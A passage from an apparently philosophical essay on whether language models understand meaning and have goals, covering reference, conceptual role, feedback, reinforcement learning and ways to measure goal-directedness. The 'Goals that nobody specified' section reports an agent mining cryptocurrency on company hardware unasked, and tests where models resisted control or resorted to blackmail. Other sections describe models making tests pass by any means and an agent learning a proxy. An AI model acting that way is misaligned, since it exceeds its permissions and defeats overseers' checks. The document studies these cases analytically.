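- **A model of the world.** Othello-GPT's board is a counterexample if we use "world model" in the minimal sense. Salvaggio defends a narrower claim, that the model's text reflects patterns in how people talk and not the current state of the world.
- **A model of the reader's state of mind.** Salvaggio finds this the hardest to accept, because companies use human feedback to fit a model's text to an imagined reader. Van Duijn and colleagues also describe work by Zhu and colleagues (2024) on stories in which a character has a false belief. Probes could read what the character believed separately from what was true, and shifting activations along the directions they found changed how well the models answered. A character isn't the reader, but this does show that a model trained on text can represent somebody's state of mind.
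- **Communicative intent.** A model's accuracy can't settle this one. It depends on what an intention is and whether the model has any goals.

Bender and Mitchell both returned to the phrase "stochastic parrot" in 2026, in *Stochastic Parrots: Frequently Unasked Questions* and *No, AI Is Not a Stochastic Parrot* respectively. Salvaggio links to both posts. Bender also discussed the phrase in an interview with the magazine IEEE Spectrum. According to a summary, AInauten's *Emily Bender Sets the Record Straight on “Stochastic Parrots”*, Bender said that the phrase only ever referred to language models that generate text, not to all AI, and was not an insult. It describes systems that produce fluent language without understanding what it means. The phrase would therefore still apply to a model that writes letters to landlords, but not to the chess program Stockfish.

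The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026) objects that the term was coined for base models, which are nothing like today's systems. That is a good reason not to treat the 2021 paper as evidence about a model of late 2026. But someone who thinks understanding requires communicative intent could reply that post-training doesn't supply any.

Bender (2026) argues more broadly in *Artificial Intelligence* that definitions of AI tend to fail because they rely on human intelligence, which is itself ill-defined. This is a fair criticism of many definitions. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's definition avoids it by referring only to goals, environments and information, but it has other problems, such as what counts as a goal.

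The comparison with parrots is older than language models. Rapaport quotes Alan Turing's 1950 remark that an oral examination can reveal whether someone really understands a subject or has "learnt it parrot fashion". This distinction can be tested, because someone who has only learnt parrot fashion should do badly when the examiner departs from familiar wording.

Some models have shown this weakness. Van Duijn and colleagues report that GPT-4 decoded messages in a simple code correctly 51% of the time when the answer was a probable sentence, but only 13% when it was improbable. The code works the same way in both cases, so a system that relied only on the rule would do equally well on both. Models also did much worse at arithmetic in base 9, where 15 + 16 makes 32 because the digits carry at nine instead of ten. Reasoning models are much better at decoding, but the probability of the answer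 still affects their accuracy. Parroting in Turing's sense is therefore a matter of degree, and we can measure it in a particular model.

### Words that inherit their reference

One reply to the octopus argument is that a model's words can refer to things it has never encountered, because people's words can too. Mandelkern and Linzen base this reply on the work of the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2023).

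In their example, Luke has never heard of the mathematician Peano until he reads one sentence, "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and texts it to a friend. The sentence is false, because Gödel proved this, but it is still about Peano. Luke's word "Peano" therefore refers to Peano, even though the only substantial thing Luke believes about him is true of Gödel. Ants that happened to trace the same sentence in the sand would not be referring to anyone. Unlike the ants, Luke belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back, through a chain of speakers and writers, to Peano.

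The text that a language model learns from has the same kind of history. Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that the grounding argument fails because the model's input is more than bare shapes. They also imagine Izzy, who has been in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth and whose only contact with the world is text on a screen. If Izzy learned to write messages using the name "Peano", most of us would accept that they were about Peano.

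The weak point is whether a language model belongs to the community in the required way. On Kripke's account, someone who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person they got it from, and it is unclear whether a model can intend this. Millière and Buckner describe two responses. Koch argues that a model's design takes the place of the intention, because developers build the model to continue existing patterns of use. Pepp argues that nobody needs the intention, since even mechanical repetition can pass on a reference. Mandelkern and Linzen leave the question open.

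A more important limitation for a functional definition is that, if reference is this easy, it is very weak evidence of comprehension. Luke refers to Peano but would fail an examination on his work. Putnam describes a speaker who can't tell elms from beeches but still refers to elms with the word "elm". So if Mandelkern and Linzen are right, a model's answer to a question about a lease refers to that lease, but it may still be wrong in every detail.

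### Libraries and newly coined names

Lederman and Mahowald start from the psychologist Alison Gopnik's view that language models are a cultural technology, like a library or a printing press. If a photocopier copies the sentence "Shakespeare was born in 1564", the copy refers to Shakespeare because the original did, and we can explain this without attributing beliefs to the photocopier.

But language models write sentences that nobody has written before. To explain how these could get their meaning from the training text, Lederman and Mahowald describe a simple program that replaces the name in a sentence with another name. It might produce "Barack Obama was born in 1564", which is false but meaningful, because its words come from meaningful text and the program reliably preserves the structure of the original. A program that drew single words at random might, very rarely, produce a sensible-looking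 sentence about Shakespeare. They think this string would have no meaning as a whole, because its words were in that order only by chance.

On their account, a language model is more like the program that replaces names. A model trained on intelligible text writes intelligible text, and one trained on gibberish would presumably write gibberish. A model's new sentences can therefore inherit meaning from its training text without the model having any beliefs or intentions.

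Lederman and Mahowald then raise a problem for this view. They asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent a name for that person and state true facts about them. GPT-4 wrote about "Marion Starlight", who was involved in the Committee of Public Safety during the French Revolution and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre. But presumably no earlier text used it for Robespierre, so the model can't have inherited the reference. They consider four groups of people whose intentions might supply it, and find a difficulty with each:

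- The people who rated the model's answers in post-training might supply it, but base models can probably do the task too.
- The developers might have intended that the model's words should mean something. But if two teams built the same model, one as a chatbot and one only to measure how probable sentences are, it would be odd if only the chatbot's words had meaning.
- The user might intend the name to refer to whoever fits the description. But a random text generator could produce the same prompt by chance, and "Marion Starlight" would still seem to refer to Robespierre.
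- Readers might give the name its reference by how they understand it. Lederman and Mahowald think this is the most promising option. But readers can also understand a sentence that the wind has formed in sand, and that sentence has no meaning of its own.

It would be simpler to say that the model *intends* "Marion Starlight" to stand for Robespierre. According to interpretationism, which is close to Dennett's view of characters as real patterns, a system has beliefs and intentions if attributing them to it explains its behaviour well. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that anyone who thinks interpretationism might be true should take newly coined names as some evidence that models have intentions.

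They partly assume that models can do this reliably. But as in the game of twenty questions, the model might not have settled on an answer. It might say that Marion Starlight was Robespierre on one run and Saint-Just on another, since Saint-Just sat on the same committee and died on the same day. The name would then have had no definite reference when the model first wrote it. If the model names Robespierre every time, and its answers to further questions also fit only him, the case for an intention is stronger.

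### Meaning as a role among other concepts

Piantadosi and Hill deny that meaning depends on reference. We understand "perpetual motion machine" although there can't be one, and we understand "postage stamp" without having considered everything that could count as one. A stamp might be made of clear glass or exist only online, and a country of intelligent ants might use scents as stamps. They argue that such words get their meaning mainly from their relations to other concepts. A stamp is roughly something you pay for and attach to a letter so that someone will deliver it.

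Writers rely on these relations, so a model can learn many of them by predicting text. On this view, the octopus understands part of what "coconut" means. It may know that coconuts grow on palms and contain a liquid that people drink, even though it doesn't know what they look like. Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as one optional part of a concept's role, and they expect that perception and action would make a model's concepts richer. They don't claim that models have all of human meaning.

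Millière and Buckner list several difficulties. If every relation contributes to a word's meaning, then learning that people can buy stamps online changes the meaning of "stamp", and perhaps also of "letter" and "payment". Two people with slightly different beliefs would then never mean quite the same thing. Relations among words also don't easily yield the conditions under which a sentence is true, as the compass example illustrates. Block's own version of the theory included a concept's links to sensory input and behaviour, which a text-only model doesn't have in any straightforward sense. And a model might learn that "stamp" often appears near "letter" without being able to draw any inference from one to the other.

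We can test the last difficulty, which makes this theory the closest of the three replies to a functional account of comprehension. A model has the role of a concept to the extent that it draws the right inferences with that concept. When GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme and then broke it, part of the role was missing or inactive. Models can also fail to infer "B is A" from "A is B". Van Duijn and colleagues note that models could name a celebrity's parent but often couldn't name the celebrity when given the parent. Models reversed such facts without difficulty when the prompt supplied them, so they could make the inference, but not from facts that training had stored in only one direction.

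### Training that rewards true statements

Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that reference matters and argue that training can provide it. The first of their theory's two parts is an indirect causal connection. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can think and talk about it because they learned of it from others. Training text connects a model to uranium in a similar way.

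The second part is a history that gives the model's internal states the function of tracking the world, so they can be wrong about it. Next-token prediction doesn't obviously provide such a history. But when human raters rank answers for truthfulness, the reward depends partly on the facts, so training favours internal states that help the model state facts correctly, and a false answer counts as a failure. Coelho Mollo and Millière think a prompt containing a few examples can temporarily make false answers count as failures in a similar way, even for a model without this training.

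One worry is that raters can only reward what they believe is true. If most of them think the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, training will favour a model that agrees. It is then unclear whether the model's states have the function of tracking facts or raters' opinions. Training with an automatic checker avoids this problem in some domains, because whether a program passes its tests doesn't depend on what anyone believes.

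*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) raises another difficulty, which is whether a model could be just as successful without this kind of grounding. If it could, grounding doesn't explain the model's success, and there is no reason to require it in a functional definition. A model could also be grounded without being successful, since Coelho Mollo and Millière say that a system's states can have the function of representing the world even if they are usually wrong. They don't claim that a grounded model understands anything.

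### Images, sensors and tools

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that giving a system images or a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for grounding, the connection between its words and the world. They imagine implants that record everything people see, hear and do from birth, and a network trained on millions of these recordings to predict the next few seconds. The network would learn how the word "dog" goes with barking, fur and the tug of a lead. But like a language model, it would learn only by predicting records that other beings had produced. If predicting text can't connect a system to the world, it is hard to see why predicting recordings would.

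This is similar to Searle's answer to the robot reply, but Coelho Mollo and Millière draw a different conclusion. They hold that meaning depends on whether a system's causal connections and learning history give its states the function of tracking the world, and that text can be enough for this.

Unlike the octopus, a model that accepts photographs can at least try to find the coconut. Its attempts may still be unreliable, since misperceived images caused most of the wrong answers in *Humanity's First Exam*.

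Tools give a model feedback on its use of words. Van Duijn and colleagues give the example of an agent that deletes a file, then tries to open it and fails, which tests its use of "delete" against what happened. They add that most of this feedback arrives as text and changes the weights only if developers use it for further training. They know of no study of whether acting in this way changes a model's internal representations.

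Salvaggio doubts that tools change much about meaning, because a model that checks whether a train has left the station still receives only more text. Salvaggio may be right about meaning, but the extra text can still determine whether the traveller gets to York on time, and that difference is part of functional comprehension.

### What each kind of objection can establish

The table separates the part of each argument that a test could check from the part that would remain if the system never failed.

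| Argument | Failure it predicts | Claim that no performance could refute |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese Room | None | Running the right program isn't enough for understanding |
| Harnad's dictionary | The system can't match words to things | Its symbols mean something only to the people who interpret them |
| Octopus | It can't cope with situations outside its text | It has no access to what speakers intend |
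| Stochastic parrots | It follows familiar wording when the question requires something else | It doesn't mean anything by what it writes |

When a predicted failure occurs, it counts against functional comprehension, but only for that system and that kind of task. GPT-4's difficulty with improbable sentences showed that it relied too much on familiar text when decoding messages. It didn't show whether GPT-4 misread leases or how well a newer model decodes messages. When the predicted failure doesn't occur, we should give up that part of the objection instead of replacing it with a prediction of failure on another task.

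The claims in the last column give no reason to lower an estimate of what a model will do. If true, they show that functional comprehension is less than the understanding we attribute to people. That could matter a great deal to someone deciding whether a model is conscious, or whether its statements count as promises or testimony. Salvaggio reads "stochastic parrot" partly in this sense, as a description of systems that produce fluent text without informed intention or accountability. The tenant, not the model, has to answer for any mistake in the letter to the landlord, so the tenant should check it. But the model's lack of accountability is no evidence that it misread clause 19.

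## Deciding what would count as having a goal

Whether a model means anything by its letter to a landlord depends partly on what, if anything, it is trying to do. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's definition depends even more directly on goals, since a system has to achieve them to count as intelligent. Some people think language models easily count as having goals. They argue that a model selects its outputs by a mathematical function, so it must be maximising something, and that whatever it maximises is its goal.

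### Any behaviour maximises something

As in the broken calculator example, we can invent a score for any machine that it maximises just by doing whatever it does. Even a score that is always 0 works, because no system can get more than 0. Maximising some score is therefore not enough to count as having a goal, since both a language model and a falling brick do it.

Such scores can't help us predict anything, because they either fit every behaviour or have to be written down after we know what the system does. A goal is worth attributing to a system only if the system could turn out not to have it. For example, we might describe a booking program as one that "buys the cheapest ticket that arrives before ten". This description picks out one ticket from almost any timetable, including timetables the program has never processed, and we might find that the program buys a different one.

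A system doesn't have to succeed every time to have such a goal. If it is given 100 timetables, each listing three trains, and buys the right ticket for 70 of them, it does far better than the 33 or so expected by chance. According to the essay *Focus*, partly pursuing a non-trivial goal shows more goal-directedness than perfectly pursuing a trivial one. The 2021 *Literature Review on Goal-Directedness* also casts doubt on the idea that goal-directedness is a yes-or-no property, although it leaves open whether all systems fit on a single scale.

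### Correcting errors

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow argued that only some machines are purposeful. They pointed out that a clock moves in an orderly way but not towards any final condition. A gun can serve somebody's purpose, but hitting a target is not part of how it works. They counted a target-seeking torpedo as purposeful because signals from the target change its course. The paper grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it, as Pickering explains in *The Birth of Cybernetics*.

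In negative feedback, the remaining error controls what the system does next. If a thermostat is set to 20°C and the room is at 17°C, the error is 3 degrees. If the heating removes half the error every ten minutes, the room reaches 18.5°C after ten minutes and 19.25°C after twenty. If someone then opens a window and the temperature falls to 16°C, the error grows to 4 degrees and the thermostat turns the heating up. A timer that ran the heating for an hour each morning might produce the same temperature on most days, but it wouldn't add heat when someone opened a window.

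Feedback doesn't guarantee success. Suppose a system that can both heat and cool has a target of 20 degrees and makes corrections two and a half times as large as the error. The temperature goes from 17 to 24.5 and then to 13.25, and the swings keep growing. Rosenblueth and colleagues compare this to patients with damage to the cerebellum, whose hands swing more and more widely as they bring a glass of water to their mouths. Such a patient plainly has the goal of drinking, so we shouldn't conclude that a system has no goal just because it fails.

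An agent system uses negative feedback if it finds that the £9 train has sold out and searches again. A chess engine does something similar when it reads the new position after each opposing move, even if it can't calculate how far away checkmate is. A base model's outputs also come back to it as inputs, but nothing compares them with a goal, and they may reinforce a mistake. For example, once a base model has answered a question with another question, the text looks more like a list of questions, so a third question becomes more likely. This resembles what engineers call positive feedback, which adds to a signal instead of correcting it.

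During pretraining, the training program and the model together do correct towards accurate prediction, but the finished base model runs without that program.

The criterion is hard to apply to actions that are too quick to correct. When a snake strikes at a frog, it gets no signal from the frog after the strike begins. Rosenblueth and colleagues count the strike as purposeful, but also say that purposeful behaviour needs some signal from the goal at some time. A model that planned everything before acting might resemble the snake, so a lack of correction during a task is weak evidence that a system has no goal.

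### Outcomes and mechanisms

Dennett proposed a broader criterion. We take the "intentional stance" towards something when we predict its behaviour by asking what it believes and wants, without working through its mechanism. McCarthy's definition of intelligence leaves "goal" undefined, and Sutton used Dennett's idea to define it. Matuschak's notes record Sutton's example of a thermostat, which someone living in the house can best understand as trying to maintain a temperature, while someone repairing it does better to think about its parts. Sutton later described a goal-achieving system as one "more usefully understood in terms of outcomes than in terms of mechanisms", as quoted in the notes *sutton2020john*.

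In Sutton's version, having a goal depends on the observer, so the same thermostat can have a goal for the resident but not for the repairer. Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, also relies on Dennett but says that goal-directedness consists of objective patterns in behaviour, which we can pick out with the intentional stance. Dung's version seems better for judging language models. If a booking system buys the cheapest punctual ticket across hundreds of timetables, it does so whether or not anyone finds the pattern useful.

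Dung thinks that we can sometimes understand a chess engine better by attributing to it a goal such as capturing the opponent's queen. Someone who plays chess can predict, without reading the engine's code, that it will take an undefended queen. Attributing the goal of correct calculation to a pocket calculator doesn't help, according to Dung, because there is no state that the calculator keeps seeking or maintaining.

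Dung's view that a base model has the goal of accurate text prediction is hard to reconcile with this verdict on the calculator. Expecting accurate predictions helps us guess what a base model will output, just as expecting correct sums helps us guess what a calculator will show. A base model doesn't seem to seek or maintain any state either, since it computes a list of probabilities and then stops.

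For Dung, though, goal-directedness is only one of five dimensions of agency. The others are:

- autonomy, which is acting without someone else's prompting and learning about the world;
- efficacy, which is affecting the world without someone else's help;
- planning over long periods;
- acting for reasons.

In Dung's account, ChatGPT has little autonomy because it does nothing until somebody prompts it, and a language model without tools has little efficacy because it only produces text. Adding tools can increase both. A system that can pay for tickets has more efficacy, and one that checks a calendar every morning without being asked has a little more autonomy. A system with such tools is also a better candidate for goal-directedness than a base model, because it can reach the same outcome by different routes.

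### Outputs selected for what they make possible

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, calls a system an agent if its outputs result from learning that is sensitive to "instrumental value", the value an output has because it leads to later rewards. For example, one network learned to play Atari video games from the score alone. Each of its moves changed what appeared on the screen, and to score well it had to make some moves that earned nothing immediately but led to points later. In contrast, the image classifier AlexNet learned from correctly labelled pictures, and its answer for one picture had no effect on which picture came next.

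The Atari network used a method called Q-learning, which keeps an estimate of how much reward will follow each action. Leaving out a discount for later rewards, it updates each estimate like this:

new value = old value + step size × (reward + best value at the next step − old value)

Suppose a booking system can buy a ticket immediately or look up the timetable first. It gets a reward of 1 for buying the right ticket and nothing for looking. If it buys at random from three trains, its average reward is 0.33. With a step size of 0.5, three successful attempts that begin with a look at the timetable change the estimates as follows:

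| After attempt | Value of looking first | Value of then buying the right ticket |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.875 |

On the second attempt, for example, looking earns no reward but leads to a step with a value of 0.5, so the value of looking rises to 0 + 0.5 × (0 + 0.5 − 0) = 0.25. After the third attempt, looking first has a higher value than buying at random, so the system has learned to look first because of what looking makes possible later.

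Butlin accepts other forms of reinforcement learning, including one that records how much reward followed each action over many complete attempts. Language model training is closer to this method, since it strengthens whole sequences of tokens that led to a correct answer. A system remains an agent after training stops, because what it learned still explains its outputs.

Butlin denies that base models are agents, because their outputs never affected their inputs during training. Even if a base model learned to choose a word by considering which words might follow it, Butlin wouldn't count this as agency if it served only to predict the next word. Butlin also excludes systems that plan using only what their programmers supplied, such as a chess engine that had learned nothing. A system that learned by copying a reinforcement learner's moves doesn't qualify either, even if the two behave identically.

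This last verdict conflicts with a functional definition, which can't treat two systems differently if they would do the same things in every situation. Butlin's reason for it is that a history of learning can set a standard by which a system's actions succeed or fail, much as natural selection gives the heart the function of pumping blood. The heart still has no goals, because on Butlin's account goals arise only when learning selects a whole system's outputs for their results over a series of interactions. That may be a good theory of where goals come from, but when judging what a system can do, it is better to treat its history as evidence. A copy will often fail in situations that its examples didn't cover. If it kept succeeding in them, a functional definition would give us no reason to deny that it had the goal.

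The criteria give these verdicts on four kinds of system:

| Criterion | Thermostat | Chess engine | Base model | Agent system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises some score | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Corrects errors towards an end | Yes | Yes, from move to move | No | Yes, if it checks results and tries again |
| Outcomes explain it better than mechanisms | For the resident but not the repairer | Yes | Disputed | Yes, if it reaches an outcome by different routes |
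| Learning selected its outputs for later results | No | Only if it learned by reinforcement | No | Yes, if its training rewarded the results of such tasks |

I think the third criterion best fits a functional definition because it comes in degrees, covers plans made in advance, and doesn't depend on a system's origins. A thermostat meets it only slightly, because it has one way of reaching one outcome and its mechanism is nearly as easy to describe as its goal. Feedback and a history of reinforcement learning are evidence that a system will meet it.

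### What training rewards and what a model learns

The word "goal" can refer to a target state, such as having a ticket to York, or to a measure of success, such as the training loss. The essay *Two notions of a goal* distinguishes the two and points out that a neural network has no "goal box" where developers could write a target. The network acquires any goals it has by learning from feedback, and they may differ from what the feedback measured.

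Suppose training rewards a model whenever the program it writes passes a set of tests. The model might learn to aim for programs that work, to make the tests pass by any available means, or to follow a collection of habits that usually lead to both. All three can earn the same reward while the tests are sound, and they lead to different behaviour only when a program can pass without working.

The objective is easy to confuse with a goal. In *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 interview, Sutton asked what goal language models have, and Dwarkesh Patel answered "Next token prediction". Sutton replied, "That's not a goal. It doesn't change the world." Predicting tokens doesn't influence which tokens arrive. Sutton was more willing to say that a system solving mathematical problems has a goal, because developers in some way give it the goal of finding a proof.

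### Why prediction doesn't reward steering

We can check Sutton's point by comparing how the two kinds of training change a model. Suppose the training text contains many transcripts of travel clerks at work. Half the clerks look up the timetable first and buy the right ticket 90% of the time. The other half guess and are right 30% of the time. The model has to predict which kind of clerk each transcript describes before the transcript reveals it. Let p be the probability the model gives to looking up the timetable, which is currently 0.5.

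In prediction training, the update raises the score for looking up when the clerk in the transcript does so, and lowers it when the clerk guesses. As in the cabinet example, the size of each push depends on how far the probability is from what happened. The pushes are +0.5 and −0.5, so on average they cancel out:

average push = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × (−0.5) = 0

The model is already predicting as well as it can. If it raised p to 0.9, its average loss on this choice would rise from 0.69 to 1.20. No later reduction in loss would make up for this, because the transcripts already exist.

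In reinforcement learning, the model plays the clerk and earns a reward of 1 for the right ticket. Its average reward is now

0.9 × p + 0.3 × (1 − p),

which is 0.6 when p is 0.5. The average push on the score for looking up is

p × (1 − p) × (0.9 − 0.3) = 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.15.

This is positive, so training makes looking up more likely. When p reaches 0.9, the average reward is 0.84. The model started with the same probabilities in both cases, but only reinforcement learning favoured the action that led to a better result.

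This shows that reinforcement learning can select for steering, but not that it always produces a goal. A habit of always looking up the timetable first would earn the same reward. Dung describes psychologists' distinction between habitual control, in which an animal learns which actions tend to work, and goal-directed control, in which it uses what it knows about the value of outcomes and which actions lead to them. A clerk acting purely from habit would open the timetable even after the customer had read out all the trains.

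The two kinds of training aren't always clearly distinct. Developers could keep only the transcripts that ended with the right ticket and train a model to predict those. Out of every 100 clerks, 45 would look up the timetable and succeed, and 15 would guess and succeed. In the remaining transcripts, the probability that a clerk looks up the timetable is therefore 45 ÷ 60 = 0.75, compared with 0.5 before. The model still learns by prediction, but the developers selected its text by results. To judge whether training could have favoured steering, we need to know whether results affected which outputs it strengthened, and we may not be able to tell that from the name of the algorithm.

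### Whether sampling is choosing

Some philosophers think that language models can't have goals of the kind that matters, however developers train them. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues as follows:

1. Moral responsibility requires an agent that can commit itself to what it does.
2. Such an agent needs thoughts that mean something to the agent itself, and it must be able to regard its actions as its own.
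3. Language models have neither. What their outputs mean depends on how people interpret them, as with the number on a thermometer.
4. Language models are therefore not morally responsible for anything.

Keshet adds, correctly, that the random selection of tokens doesn't amount to a choice, because randomness doesn't make anyone the author of an action. Tossing a coin between two trains wouldn't give the booking system a goal. But a system can still have a goal when its selection is partly random. If it gives the £9 train a probability of 0.98 and the others 0.01 each, it will nearly always buy the right ticket. Setting the temperature to zero removes the sampling, so that the system always takes the most probable token, but the explanation for its choice stays the same.

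Keshet also writes that sampling plays no part in training. This is true of training on fixed text, but reinforcement learning samples a model's own answers and rewards some of them. Keshet's account of the mechanism therefore leaves out the stage of training that could select for steering.

The conclusion about responsibility may still be correct, but it doesn't settle whether a system has goals in the functional sense. A guard dog isn't morally responsible for biting a postman, but it can have the goal of keeping him out. Keshet objects that the intentional stance only helps us predict a system and doesn't establish that its beliefs mean anything to it. Under a functional definition, though, a system has a goal if attributing one to it reliably predicts its behaviour in new situations.

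### From answering questions to having goals

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, start from ordinary observations, such as that Claude answers when someone asks it for the capital of Spain. We normally infer from a correct answer that someone knows the answer, and from an action that someone has a goal. Cappelen and Dever think we should make the same inferences about language models unless we find a good reason not to. On their view, someone who accepts that Claude answered the question but refuses to infer that it knows the answer or has a goal needs to explain why Claude is different.

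Defenders of this argument insist that it rests on evidence, not on a functional definition of the mind. If we see Jones standing over a corpse with a knife, we conclude that he is probably the murderer, although he could be innocent. They argue that the Chinese Room likewise shows at most that our evidence about language models could be misleading, which we already knew.

Cappelen and Dever's reply is good, but a model's behaviour is weaker evidence of goals than they suggest. They argue that people are excellent at detecting minds, since we hardly ever mistake a pavement for something with beliefs. A language model, however, learns from trillions of words written by people who have goals, so it will tend to write as if it had goals whether or not it does. This makes the usual signs of goals less reliable. A single answer also doesn't show which goal, if any, the model has. The answer "Madrid"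 would fit a goal of informing the user, a goal of winning the user's approval, or no goal at all, if the system just completes the text with a likely answer.

To choose between these explanations, we would have to see what the system does when they predict different behaviour. Goldstein and Levinstein find the evidence on this inconclusive. They point out that nearly every theory of belief and desire requires dispositions to act as well as internal representations. They think the question about dispositions applies first to chatbots, and the question about representations to the underlying models. In Keshet's example of unstable dispositions, a model might assert in one conversation that people ought to keep their promises and justify breaking them in another. If its position changed whenever the wording did, that would be a much better reason to deny that it had a lasting commitment than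 the fact that it samples its tokens.

### Goals that nobody specified

Developers might also give a system goals without meaning to. *Goals Without Authors* (2026), an essay by the AI safety organisation LawZero, uses the term "implicit agency" for goal-directed behaviour that emerges without anyone designing it. The essay contrasts this with explicit agency, in which developers put a model in a loop with instructions to keep acting until it finishes a task.

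LawZero suggests that both main stages of training contribute. In pretraining, a model learns to imitate people who are pursuing goals, including bad ones. Reinforcement learning then pushes it away from predicting the whole range of human text and towards acting as one coherent agent. If pretraining supplies patterns of goal-directed behaviour and reinforcement learning selects among them by their results, this account is compatible with Butlin's view that copying an agent doesn't produce one, despite the apparent conflict over pretraining. In the example of the clerks, prediction taught the model both ways of working, and reward favoured one of them.

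In December 2025, researchers at the Chinese company Alibaba reported that one of their AI agents had opened a connection to an outside computer and used the company's processors to mine cryptocurrency. This is LawZero's main example from outside the laboratory. Nobody had asked the agent to do this, so it may have been pursuing a goal it wasn't given. But it might also have copied a sequence of steps that often appear together in its training data, or treated extra resources as useful for its assigned task. To tell these explanations apart, we would need to know whether it kept trying when blocked, and whether it stopped mining once the money could no longer help with its task.

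LawZero also cites tests in which models resisted control or resorted to blackmail, and acknowledges that some of the set-ups were contrived. It uses these cases to argue for an alternative, a system whose core estimates whether statements are true and never acquires the drives behind such behaviour. The evidence doesn't yet establish LawZero's view that implicit agency is the single root cause of all this behaviour. The possibility still matters because it means we can't learn all the goals a system might have by reading its instructions.

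### Goals that someone else supplied

People who deny that language models have goals often say that the goals belong to the user who wrote the prompt or to the company that trained the model. This objection wouldn't apply to a goal that nobody supplied. But most of what agent systems do begins with an instruction, so we need to know whether being assigned a goal counts as having one.

A manager might tell a human travel clerk, "Get this customer to York before ten as cheaply as possible." The clerk didn't think of this goal and may not care about the customer. Yet if the £9 train sells out, the clerk looks for another that arrives in time, and if the customer's meeting moves to the afternoon, the clerk switches to a later £6 train. We explain these choices by the goal of getting the customer to York cheaply and on time. It would be strange to say that only the manager had that goal, especially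 if the manager had since forgotten about it.

An agent system with the same instruction can make the same choices for the same reason. It may also form smaller goals the user never mentioned, such as checking whether a cheap ticket allows changes. If we don't count the system's goal because somebody assigned it, we can't count the clerk's either.

The clerk took the job for the salary, can refuse an instruction and has other plans for the evening. A system that stops when its task ends may have nothing comparable. In Dung's terms, the clerk has much more autonomy. The difference in autonomy matters if we want to know whether the system would act without instructions or who should answer for a mistake. But it doesn't change the explanation of why the system bought a ticket for another train when the first sold out.

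A critic could reply that the goal is only in the prompt, because the system stops pursuing it once we delete the instruction. But a clerk might also need a written work order and not know what to do without it. In both cases the instruction is part of what we are judging, so we have to specify the prompt when we say which system we mean.

An instruction isn't enough to give a system a goal either. A clerk can ignore the manager, and a model can have "buy the cheapest punctual ticket" in its prompt but always buy the last ticket on the list. On Butlin's account, if reinforcement learning gave the system its goals, its more basic goal might be whatever earned reward, and it might follow the prompt only because this usually earned reward in training. Similarly, if an employee works only for a bonus, the assigned task still explains most of what the employee does, until doing the task is no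 longer the way to earn the bonus.

### Goals without desires

Dung uses "preferences" and "wants" as synonyms for goals in the minimal sense, but in everyday speech a desire often involves more than a goal. The clerk may find bookings tedious and not care whether anyone reaches York, yet still spend all morning competently pursuing the goal of getting people there. Someone else may long to visit York for years and never act on that desire.

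People disagree about what a desire requires. Cappelen and Dever, for example, answer the objection that language models can't have desires because they can't feel pleasure or displeasure. If desires do require feelings, we would have to know whether a system is conscious before we could say it had desires. But we don't need to know whether it is conscious to test whether it keeps choosing the cheapest train that arrives on time when the timetable changes.

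The difference also matters for how we should treat these systems. Goldstein and Levinstein note that, on one important view, to harm something is to frustrate its desires. Dung holds that goal-directedness in the minimal sense isn't enough for moral status, because a system's interests may not matter to it. If the York train sells out and the booking system can't find another, the system has failed to achieve its goal, but that alone doesn't mean it is disappointed.

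## Measuring whether a model pursues a goal

A booking system that fails to get a traveller to York may have had that goal but lacked the ability, or it may never have had the goal. A system that buys the right ticket may only have followed a habit that happened to lead to it. Four steps help to tell these cases apart:

1. Name a candidate goal precisely enough that the system could turn out not to have it, such as buying the cheapest ticket that arrives before ten.
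2. Keep the goal fixed and vary the route. If the £9 train sells out or the timetable lists the trains in a different order, a system with this goal should still find the best ticket available.
3. Keep the timetable and the software fixed and vary the goal. If the traveller now wants the earliest arrival, the system should buy the £14 ticket.
4. Separate inability from indifference. If the system buys the wrong ticket, check whether it can read the timetable and compare prices when that is all it has to do.

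The second step exposes habits that work only in familiar conditions. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that earned a reward for collecting a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run to the right instead of seeking the coin, and nobody could have detected this without moving the coin.

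The third step detects a system that pursues the same goal regardless of its instructions. Such a system might cope very well with sold-out trains and still buy the cheapest punctual ticket for a traveller who asked for the earliest one.

### How well a goal predicts choices

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) quantifies Dennett's idea. It defines a system as directed at a goal to the extent that assuming the system pursues that goal predicts its choices better than chance.

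Suppose that a booking system repeatedly chooses between two trains, only one of which arrives on time, and picks the punctual one 90% of the time. To predict its choices from the goal, we also have to allow for its mistakes. MacDermott and colleagues do this with a family of predictions, one for each level of success the system could have. Each prediction is as random as it can be while still achieving that level. If the punctual train is worth 1 and the late one −1, the predictions take the form

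P(punctual) = e^β ÷ (e^β + e^(−β)),

where β measures how reliably the system serves the goal. A β of 0 gives 50%, and a very large β gives almost 100%. The best fit for this system is β = ln 3, or about 1.10, which gives exactly 90%.

The score is the average logarithm of the probability that this prediction gave to the system's actual choices, minus the same average for a pure guess:

- for the goal-based prediction, 0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1 = −0.33
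- for a guess, ln 0.5 = −0.69
- score = −0.33 − (−0.69) ≈ 0.37 nats

(A nat is the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms, as the bit goes with base 2.) Other rates of success give these scores:

| How often it picks the punctual train | Score in nats |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 80% | 0.19 |
| 90% | 0.37 |
| 100% | 0.69 |
| 10% | 0.37 |

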